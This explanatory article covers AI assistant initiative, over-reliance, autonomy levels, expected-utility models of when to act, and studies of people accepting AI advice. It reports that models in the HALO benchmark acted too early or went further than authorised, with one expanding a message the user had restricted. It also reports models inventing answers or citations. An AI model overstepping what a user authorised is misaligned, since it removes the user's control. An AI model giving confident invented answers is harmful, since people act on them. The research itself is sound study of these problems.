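# How much initiative an AI assistant should take: over-reliance, paternalism and user expertise

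## What offloading, reliance and initiative mean

An AI assistant is a program that does mental work for a person, such as answering questions, writing text and code and, in recent products, operating other software. Its initiative is how much it starts, decides and does without being asked. More initiative saves the user effort, but the user may stop checking the work or lose the practice needed to check it, and unwanted help can get in the way. Psychologists, education researchers and interface designers have each studied parts of this problem, using overlapping but slightly different terms.

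Take two people who ask an assistant for the same thing. An accountant has closed her company's books every month for years but has never used Python, a common programming language. She wants a script that compares the bank statement with the ledger and lists every entry that fails to match, a job known as reconciliation. A trainee programmer, who must learn to write scripts of this kind, asks for the same one. (The accountant is adapted from an example in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding assistant, Claude Code.)

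Suppose the assistant returns a correct script within a minute. The accountant has what she came for. She can test it against last month's books, and she has no particular reason to learn Python. The trainee also has a working script, but he has skipped the practice the exercise was meant to give him. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 developers, in which those who learned an unfamiliar Python library with AI help scored lower on a later comprehension quiz. A patient lesson with hints would have served the trainee better, but it would have wasted the accountant's evening.

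### Cognitive offloading

Both people are doing cognitive offloading, which means handing part of one's mental work to a tool or another agent, whether or not this does harm. The standard definition in psychology, from Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), is narrower. It covers only physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process, so as to reduce the mental demand, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. The wider definition suits assistants better, and it also fits the way people have always offloaded onto each other. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, mention asking someone for a reminder and borrowing a skill one lacks.

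Much of this offloading is sensible. In experimental tasks, reminders can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, but each reminder takes time to set, so it is better to use them selectively. People once had the same worries about calculators that they now have about AI assistants. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

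We don't yet know whether language models will follow the calculator's record. One reason for doubt is that they can take over a wider range of work. A student with a calculator still decides what to calculate and why, but a student with a language model can hand over those decisions too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) borrows Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for this habit of adopting an AI system's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. The accountant has offloaded the coding if she specifies every matching rule and tests the result, but she has surrendered the reconciliation itself if she uploads the statement and files whatever comes back. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) say that the harm to skill depends on what a learner hands over relative to the ability the learner is trying to build.

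### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance concerns what people do with the work an assistant returns. Over-reliance is accepting an assistant's output or action when one should have checked, changed or rejected it. Under-reliance is rejecting or redoing an assistant's work when it was right. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, so someone who distrusts an assistant may still accept its answer because a deadline is near. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces both ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures.

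| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Assistant is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Ibrahim and colleagues give a well-known case from the lower left cell, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. An accountant who reconciles the whole ledger by hand after the script has done it correctly belongs in the upper right cell.

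How much a person uses an assistant doesn't measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100, and two users each accept its answer 90 times. The first accepts all the right answers and rejects the ten wrong ones. The second accepts the ten wrong answers and 80 right ones, and rejects the other ten right ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, but the first user made no errors of reliance and the second made 20. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this objection to two common measures, the rate at which people agree with advice and the rate at which they switch their answer after seeing it, because neither takes account of whether the advice was correct.

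Most experimenters get round this difficulty by asking people for their own answer before showing them the assistant's. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 studies did so. The person's first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Two measures use only the cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, so agreeing with good advice from the start doesn't count as reliance. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switched to the right answer when they began wrong and the assistant was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people kept their right answer when the assistant was wrong.

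These measures are clean, but the situation they describe is somewhat artificial. The accountant has no first answer to record because she cannot write the script, and few people do a whole job before asking for help with it. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that a language model's output may be partly right. If a script matches 29 kinds of transaction correctly but mishandles refunds, the right response is to keep most of it.

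The table also doesn't show whether a person checked the advice or learned from it, and both matter here. Someone who accepts a correct script unread lands in the upper left cell by luck, and the same habit will fail when the next script is wrong. The trainee's reliance also counts as appropriate in the table, because the work he accepted was correct, but he learned little. Maier and colleagues observe that research on reliance is mostly about how people should treat advice that may be wrong, whereas even correct help can harm a learner. Ibrahim and colleagues use a separate word, overdependence, for a lasting pattern in which someone substitutes a system for their own judgement and learning, which can develop even if every answer is correct.

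### Finishing a task and learning it

So assessing the trainee's request means considering his goal as well as his result. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) measured both immediate performance and later memory. In the first experiment, 172 students copied arrangements of twelve pictures on a tablet, and could uncover the model as often as they liked instead of memorizing it. Half of them had to wait two seconds for each look. These students looked less often and copied less well, but remembered the arrangements better in an unexpected test. In a second experiment, offloading still harmed memory when people knew the test was coming. In a third, knowing about the test almost entirely offset the memory loss in people who were forced to offload as much as possible. Remembering pictures is very different from learning to program, but the results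 suggest that intending to learn can protect a person who offloads, though not reliably.

Education researchers make a related distinction between instrumental help-seeking, in which the learner asks for just enough support to carry on alone, and executive help-seeking, in which the learner asks someone else to produce the solution. The trainee's request is instrumental when he or she asks why two dates that look identical don't match. Maier and colleagues apply this distinction to language models and find that the risk to learning comes from executive requests. The accountant's request is executive, but she is not trying to learn to program.

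One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, counts reliance as acceptable if it meets this test. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. The test is reasonable, but an assistant often doesn't know enough about the person to apply it, since the accountant and the trainee may type the same sentence. If the assistant wrongly guesses that the accountant wants to learn Python and withholds the script so that she will, that is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices without their consent and for their own good.

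### Three kinds of experience

The word "expert" is similarly ambiguous. Domain expertise is how well a person understands the problem the task is about, tool experience is how much they have used the assistant, and task familiarity is how often they have done this kind of task. The accountant knows reconciliation thoroughly and has done it by hand many times, but has never automated it and may be new to the assistant. The trainee may have used assistants every day since school but know nothing about ledgers.

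The differences show when the script goes wrong. If it drops refunds dated on the last day of the month, the accountant will probably see that the totals are off, but she cannot find the faulty line. The trainee cannot check the totals, but he might find the line quickly if someone told him there was a fault.

Anthropic likewise treats expertise as specific to the task and distinct from job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust, while the accountant who states exactly which rules the script must enforce counts as an expert at her task. Claude rated expertise from session transcripts, based on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. But long practice with an assistant also teaches people to give precise directions and ask for checks, so the ratings may mix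 some tool experience into domain expertise. Laboratory research on reliance has a different gap, since the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were lay people or crowd workers.

### A ladder of initiative

Suppose the assistant comes across fourteen duplicate invoices in the ledger while writing the accountant's script, and she has not mentioned them. It could respond at any of five levels.

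| Rung | What the assistant does about the duplicates |
|---|---|
| 1. Answer when asked | Mentions them only if she asks about duplicates |
| 2. Offer | Points them out and offers to help remove them |
| 3. Act after approval | Prepares the deletion and runs it once she agrees |
| 4. Act and report | Deletes them and tells her afterwards |
| 5. Act silently | Deletes them without telling her |

Help on the first rung is reactive, meaning that it answers a request. From the second rung up, the help in this example is proactive because the accountant did not request it. The important change comes at the fourth rung, where the assistant makes the decision instead of the accountant. On the fifth, she also cannot object, because she does not know that anything happened. Askell and colleagues place a comparable case near the second rung. They say that an assistant fixing one bug should point out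 others it notices, but need not fix them. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier scale by Isbell and Pierce, which runs from the user doing everything to the system acting on the user's behalf, with highlighting and suggesting in between.

An assistant can take different levels of initiative at the same time. It may choose variable names on its own but ask before changing the ledger. Even a direct request leaves many decisions open. In the sessions Anthropic studied, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it), and each instruction led to around ten actions on average. The percentages depend on what an automated classifier counted as a meaningful decision, but the imbalance is large.

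*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. The essay distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role in each.

| User's role | Who leads the work | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on demand and may suggest | Directs everything; the agent carries out its own suggestions only after approval |
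| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both do parts of the work | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and seeks the user's views | Gives feedback, requests changes or pauses the work, but may be unable to take it over |
| 4. Approver | The agent, which turns to the user for blockers and consequential actions | Approves or refuses, and can name in advance the actions that need approval |
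| 5. Observer | The agent alone | Reads activity logs and has an emergency off-switch |

The roles do not match the rungs one to one, because a role covers a whole job and a rung only a single act. An operator's assistant stays on the first three rungs. A collaborator's or consultant's agent does much of its work on the fourth rung, and the main difference between those two roles is whether the user can take that work back. The misleading name is "approver", which suggests the third rung even though the agent waits for approval only on a short list of actions and decides the rest by itself. An observer's agent keeps a log, but nobody has to read it.

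The essay mainly argues that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. The essay recommends the operator role for high-stakes work that demands expertise, and the approver role for jobs with many low-stakes decisions. Where the user wants to build a skill, it favours the operator and collaborator roles, which would suit the trainee. These recommendations are based on reasoning about design, not on experiments with users.

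The underlying disagreement predates language models. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Shneiderman wanted interfaces that people control directly, with visible options and predictable results, because people who feel in control can take responsibility for what they do. Maes replied that computing had grown too complex, and its users too busy and untrained, for direct control to be enough, so people would have to delegate to software that learns their preferences and takes initiative. When challenged that such agents make users dumb, Maes conceded that someone who never repairs a car never learns about cars, but denied that this was a problem as long as a mechanic is available: "I want to learn about other things instead."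 That answer works for the accountant but not for the trainee, who is roughly in the position of an apprentice mechanic. Maes also said that Shneiderman was designing for professionals who work with well-organised data, while she was designing for untrained users of the disorderly early Web. By the end, both accepted that delegation needs a good interface under the user's control. Abbas and colleagues recount that Eric Horvitz later called the opposition a "false dichotomy" and set out principles for combining the two approaches.

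## How an assistant decides whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that takes initiative has to guess what its user wants, and some of its guesses will be wrong. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that software should calculate the expected value to the user of acting, asking and staying silent, then choose the option with the highest value. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start the next step.) Several recent systems for timing an AI assistant's help use a version of this calculation.

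### Horvitz's expected-utility model

The software estimates p, the probability that the user has a certain goal, such as arranging a meeting. It bases this estimate on evidence such as the text of an email the user has just opened. Someone must also give each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. If the software can only act or do nothing, there are four outcomes, because the user either has the goal or doesn't.

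| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | Wanted help | Unwanted help |
| Software does nothing | Missed help | Welcome silence |

An option's expected utility is the average of the two utilities in its row, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

expected utility = p × (utility if the user has the goal) + (1 − p) × (utility if not)

Plotted against p, each option gives a straight line. Acting does badly when p is near 0 and well when p is near 1, and doing nothing does the reverse, so the lines cross. The software should stay silent below the crossing point and act above it. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives the position of this threshold:

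threshold = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

The loss is how much worse it is to help than to stay silent when the user doesn't want help, and the gain is how much better it is to help than to stay silent when the user does. If the loss and gain are equal, the software should act when p, the probability that the user wants help, is above 0.5. If the loss is three times the gain, p has to be above 0.75.

Asking the user adds a third line. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user does want help, asking is usually worth a little less than acting. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and it is often the highest of the three in the middle of the range, where the assistant is unsure whether the user wants help. This produces two thresholds, one between staying silent and asking, and one between asking and acting. If questions are annoying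 enough, asking is never the best option.

The thresholds also change with the situation, because the utilities do. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating hard on another task, so the threshold for acting rises. It is less of a nuisance on a large screen, where a new window covers less of the user's work. Missed help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold falls.

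### LookOut and the timing of offers

Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's Outlook email software. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, LookOut waited, asked whether the user wanted help, or acted without asking. Its developers had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

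When LookOut acted, it worked out the date and time from the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If the guess was wrong, the user could close the window and nothing was saved. If the message was too vague to work out a time, LookOut showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that software in general do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly.

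Even a welcome offer can come too early, while the person is still reading. To find the right delay, Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. The time increased with the length of the message, along an S-shaped curve that levelled off. LookOut used a curve of this kind to delay its help, and could fit a new one to each user. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared after a wait that depended on p. Users could also set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

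Horvitz reports these timing data but no trial of whether people worked better with LookOut than without it. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) provides some evidence of the harm bad guesses can do, from an earlier Microsoft project. Experts in a separate room watched people use Excel and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The users took even mistaken advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. This convinced the experts that they had guessed the users' goal correctly, so they gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x").

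The Lumière prototype considered the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task when it estimated whether someone needed help. Microsoft based the Office Assistant in Office '97 on Lumière, but left out the model of the user's competence and the prototype's method of deciding when to offer help unasked.

### A worked example: the second bug

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix one bug, and the assistant notices a second. Let p be the chance that the programmer wants the second bug fixed too. She might not, perhaps because a colleague is already working on it or another part of the program depends on the faulty behaviour. The assistant can fix the second bug, offer to fix it or say nothing. The utilities below are invented.

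| Option | Value if the fix is wanted | Value if it is unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix it | 1 | 0 | p |
| Offer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p |
| Say nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

Silence and offering are equally good when 1 − 0.8p = 0.6 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.40. Offering and fixing are equally good when 0.6 + 0.2p = p, which gives p = 0.75. So the assistant should stay silent when p is below 0.40, offer when it is between 0.40 and 0.75, and fix the bug without asking when it is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, offering is worth 0.70, silence 0.60 and fixing 0.50.

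The norm Askell and colleagues set for such bugs amounts to choosing the middle band by default, which is sensible if the assistant is seldom sure what the programmer wants. But they also list unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying.

An expert would probably have found the second bug anyway, so she loses less if the assistant stays silent, even when she wants the fix. If the value of silence in that case rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and everything else stays the same, offering becomes worthwhile only once p reaches 0.67. The threshold is higher because the assistant should count only what it adds to what the expert would have done without it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise calls for reliable estimates of the "incremental" value of an intervention.

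But the same expert may also quickly spot and undo an unwanted fix. If that raises the value of an unwanted fix from 0 to 0.5, the expected utility of fixing becomes 0.5 + 0.5p, and offering is never the best option. The assistant should say nothing up to p = 0.56 and fix the bug above that, since reversing an occasional mistake is less trouble for her than answering questions.

For a learner, the first set of values applies again, except that a wanted fix is worth 0.3 less because the learner loses practice. Fixing is then worth at most 0.7, and offering is worth at least 0.7 whenever the value of fixing comes close to that, so acting unasked is never the best choice.

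| User | Say nothing | Offer | Fix unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programmer | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| Expert who would find the bug | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| The same expert, with easy undo | Below 0.56 | Never | Above 0.56 |
| Learner | Below 0.40 | Above 0.40 | Never |

At p = 0.6, the assistant should offer the fix to the original programmer, stay silent with the expert, and make the fix for the expert who can easily undo it. Expertise can therefore lower or raise the right level of initiative, because it reduces how much help adds but can also reduce the damage from help that goes wrong. These two effects don't depend on the numbers in this example, although the exact thresholds do.

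Asking permission protects a learner's practice only if the learner still does some of the work. The calculation kept the value of a wanted offer at 0.8, which makes sense if the assistant points to the faulty line and leaves the repair to the learner. If the learner clicks "yes" and the assistant does the repair, the learner still loses the practice. Subtracting 0.3 from the value of a wanted offer as well restores the earlier result that the assistant should act unasked above 0.75.

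A model that counts only immediate utility would not include the 0.3 deduction for the learner, which someone had to add to the calculation. Without it, the learner and the original programmer would have the same threshold, and the assistant would take over the learner's work whenever it was confident enough that the result would please him.

### How recent assistants learn when to intervene

A working product needs a source for both the probabilities and the utilities, and the makers of the code editor Cursor used programmers' reactions. Cursor's Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a high reward. In their simplified version, the reward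 is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for silence. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. This is Horvitz's threshold with a loss of 0.25 and a gain of 0.75, although the model does not have to calculate a probability explicitly.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers seem to have lost little by seeing fewer suggestions. A threshold of 25 per cent still allows three rejections for each acceptance. That threshold may be fine for a suggestion that a programmer can ignore by continuing to type, but it would be far too low for deleting invoices.

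General assistants can offer more kinds of help. *Proactive Agent* (2024) introduced ProactiveBench, a test that uses records of people's activity in coding, writing and daily life, and counts a false alarm when the agent offers help that the user does not need. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used ProactiveBench to test a system that estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept it. The system offers help only if the probability of acceptance reaches a threshold, which rises as the need becomes less likely. If a false alarm and a missed chance to help are treated as equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent when the user certainly needs help and 83 per cent when the probability of need is 20 per cent.

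Among earlier systems, false alarms made up 51.9 per cent of offers from GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and 50.2 per cent of those from a model trained with the *Proactive Agent* method. The figure for PRISM was 22.9 per cent, but much of that improvement came from starting with a better model. Before training, the model that Fu and colleagues used already had a false-alarm rate of 26.7 per cent, though it caught only 74 per cent of the cases in which help was wanted. Training raised this to 99 per cent. A panel of three language models decided which offers counted as wanted, and agreed with human volunteers on 89 per cent of a sample of 229 events.

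The same experiments show that the threshold formula works only if the probability estimates are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. When Fu and colleagues applied their variable threshold to the untrained model's estimates, it produced more false alarms and more missed help than a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The system also has to estimate need and acceptance separately. When it treated every user as needing help and estimated only acceptance, false alarms rose to 62.5 per cent, because people often accept suggestions that are useful but badly timed.

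Newer models still intervene too much. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models access to simulated email, calendars, files and payments for 50 invented people. As events unfolded, each model could look things up and then do nothing, alert the user, prepare an action or carry it out. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and rejected 3,575. In 61.2 per cent of those, the model had acted too early or gone further than it should have. The results for the five proprietary models, as percentages of all their responses, were as follows:

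| Model | Took no action | Too early | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 27.6 | 19.3 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 | 26.3 | 14.8 | 51.8 |

The two best models also held back most often. When Pei and colleagues compared the two Gemini models at the same 623 moments, the more active one gained 6 percentage points from additional acceptable help but lost 21 points by acting when it should have stayed silent. A model also has to stay silent at the right moments. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took no action in 21 per cent of cases, yet only 41.5 per cent of its responses were accepted.

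Some responses came at the right time but were still rejected. Among these, alerts tended to contain too little and completed actions tended to go too far. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive. The scenarios deliberately included moments when it was too early to act, so these results do not show how often assistants overstep in ordinary use.

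Some false alarms are also a matter of taste. *ProAgent* (2025), which describes an assistant that uses sensor data, gives the example of offering price comparisons to someone browsing products. An annotator may mark the offer as unnecessary, but the shopper may welcome it. The system avoided some of these errors by inferring a persona, a short description of the user, from earlier feedback.

A new assistant has no user feedback to work from, so Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried using simulated people instead. They took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection based on US census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At points during the week, an assistant offered help, and the simulated person accepted or rejected it and explained why. This produced about 100,000 examples, labelled by five kinds of preference: timing, priorities,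 autonomy, communication style and adaptation to context. The researchers used the examples to train a model small enough to run on a phone.

Before training, the model's decisions to speak or stay silent matched the simulated users' wishes 14 per cent of the time. Training on suitable replies alone raised this to 39 per cent, and training that also identified the relevant preferences raised it to 82 per cent. The system could then adapt to an individual user on the phone itself, without retraining the model. After a rejection, it adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction of the user's feedback.

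It is less clear how much of this carries over to real people. With individual adaptation, the timing score was 0.88 when GPT-4.1 simulated the user, but 0.55 when Claude Sonnet 4 did and 0.40 when Llama 3.1 70B did. The assistant had apparently learned patterns specific to GPT-4.1's simulated users as well as more general ones. Increasing the number of personas from 100 to 1,000 did not improve timing further. When 34 human participants compared pairs of responses to everyday situations, they chose the personalised one 62 per cent of the time, a modest preference given that chance would produce 50 per cent. They were also judging short storyboards rather than using the assistant in their daily lives.

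### What the user does not know

All these systems try to predict what a person wants or will accept. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2025) objects that this leaves out what the person knows. The paper distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. An assistant that is uncertain whether the accountant wants refunds matched by date or by reference number can ask her. But if neither of them has thought about currency conversion, the assistant can't ask about it or estimate a probability for it. The assistant may be confident, and even well calibrated on the questions it does consider, while working on an incomplete version of the task.

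Kaur and colleagues accept that the kind of dialogue Horvitz proposed can bring out wishes people have not stated, but they argue that it seldom reveals considerations missing from both sides' understanding of the task. More initiative can make this worse, because an assistant that acts early may change the situation and remove the signs that it had misunderstood. They therefore want assistants to model what a user knows, is unsure of and has left unsaid, and to limit how far they act on this understanding. They base the limits on a framework from research on employees' initiative, which has a core of fixed duties where people should not improvise, a surrounding zone where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected, and an outer boundary beyond which initiative becomes overreach.

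This is an argument about design. No experiment shows that such an assistant would do better, and estimating what someone knows is hard. The argument also applies less to Horvitz's mathematics than to what designers put into it. His model already includes the value of a correctable mistake, as the example of the expert with easy undo showed, and Lumière included the user's expertise in its estimate of need. The stronger part of the objection concerns the data. *PASK* (2026), for example, defines its goal as the total value of help over time minus a penalty for interruptions. That formula counts future help, but it has no separate term for what the user understands or learns. The five preferences in the persona study don't cover understanding or learning separately either.

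Whether a user accepts a warning reveals little about her reasons. Suppose the assistant warns an accountant that her bank records payments in another time zone, so some payments made late in the day will appear under the wrong date. She may dismiss the warning because she doesn't see why it matters, or because she already knows that the bank corrects the dates before sending the statement. The assistant should explain the problem in the first case and drop the subject in the second. A system that learns only from her click would treat both as false alarms.

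## Why people stop checking what an assistant does

It can be as hard to tell why a user accepted a suggestion as why they dismissed a warning. An accountant may approve this month's reconciliation because she has compared the totals, or because the last twenty were right and she has stopped checking. Decades before language models existed, psychologists were studying how people stop checking the automated machinery they supervise.

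### Automation bias, complacency and Bainbridge's argument

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of weighing other evidence. The accountant shows it if she files the script's total even though the bank statement in front of her gives a different one. Complacency is monitoring a system less after it has worked well for a while. If the script skips a page of the statement without an error message, a complacent accountant misses the omission because she has stopped checking for them. The two overlap, and an experimenter who sees only that someone accepted a wrong answer often can't tell which caused it.

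People may stop checking an assistant because they rarely find a mistake. If it is right 99 times in 100, then 99 checks in 100 find nothing, so stopping need not be laziness. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead act on a general view of how competent the system is. This would explain why adding explanations to an AI system's advice has often failed to reduce over-reliance, since people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Relying on a general view works well until the system handles a case badly, and the error is easy to miss because a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one.

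The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants. As Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) summarise her argument in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, designers automate the routine cases and leave the exceptions to a person, but that person used to practise the judgement exceptions require by handling the routine cases. Suppose the script reconciles the accounts for two years, and then the bank changes how it records refunds. The accountant now has to notice the fault and correct the books, but she hasn't matched a refund by hand since the script arrived, and her successor may never have done so.

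Bainbridge's argument applies even to people who are willing to check, because they may still lack the skill to do it. It also implies that a more reliable assistant can leave its user less prepared for exceptions, since they come up less often. Lee and colleagues extend the argument to people who think critically only when the stakes are high, and so get little practice at it. Whether people actually lose skill after using AI is a separate question, which experiments have examined.

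### Accepting wrong advice

In July 2026, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reported that access to AI advice had cut "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent. The figures come from five experiments with 3,132 people, which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The drop in "I don't know" answers is from the second experiment and was the largest of the five, while the accuracy figures are averages over the last three experiments for people who had no money at stake.

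All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model would invent answers. In the first experiment the model replied live, but about a tenth of the requests failed, so the later experiments used three stored replies for each question and showed one at random.

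Only two of the 18 stored replies gave an answer that the researchers' scoring key would accept (a white kit and a green turtle), so a person who copied every reply would have scored about 11 per cent. That is close to the 9 per cent that people with AI access actually scored.

In the last three experiments, the researchers also offered some participants money: 10 cents for a correct answer, a 10-cent loss for a wrong one and nothing for "I don't know". The fourth experiment reminded them of these terms at every question. Its results were as follows, in rounded percentages of all answers, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

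| | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2 | 11 | 88 |
| No AI, money at stake | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI available, money at stake | 8 | 16 | 76 |

People were more careful when money was at stake. Those with AI access consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more correct answers, but they still did far worse than people without it. At these rates, a participant with AI access would lose about 36 cents over the six questions and one without it would lose about 3 cents, while someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would lose nothing.

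People with access to AI also felt more confident in their answers. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, they rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without AI. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. In the fifth experiment, which displayed it automatically beside every question, "I don't know" answers fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

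Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose own assistant is normally right about films has some reason to believe this one. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because it means some people gave up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for a wrong one.

The experiments leave open what happens when advice is usually right, in which case it might be mostly a gain that fewer people say "I don't know." When the researchers tried the same questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, though all three failed on the hardest question. The results therefore show how people treat a confident wrong answer, but not how often ordinary users receive one.

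*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), an earlier experiment, used advice of more mixed quality. In it, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects and could revise their answers after seeing a GPT model's advice. They took some of the advice and resisted some, but whether it was correct had no significant effect on how much weight they gave it.

### What workers say about their own checking

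Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. The respondents said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of these tasks. For each task, they also rated on a five-point scale their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

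People were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely to when they had more confidence in themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with half the odds of reporting critical thinking (coefficient −0.69). Each extra point of confidence in oneself went with about 30 per cent higher odds (0.26), and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output went with about 36 per cent higher odds (0.31). A person's general trust in AI made no clear difference once the statistical model included their confidence about the particular task.

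The respondents' explanations fit this pattern. Eighty-three mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they had no time. A sales representative with a daily quota said there wasn't much room to ponder the result. Another 58 said the output was hard to inspect, for example because they didn't know the subject. Telling this last group to think harder would do little good. Like the people Bainbridge described, they are supervising work they can't judge, although some of them never had the skill to judge it.

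Lee and colleagues don't claim that confidence causes people to check more or less. Reflective people may become confident in their work because they check it. Confidence is also different from expertise, so an overconfident person may check a lot and still miss the errors.

The measure of critical thinking also has problems, because it depends on what people noticed and remembered. Some respondents confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into thinking about it, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. An experiment described in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, shows how inaccurate such self-reports can be. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally strongly, but the agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

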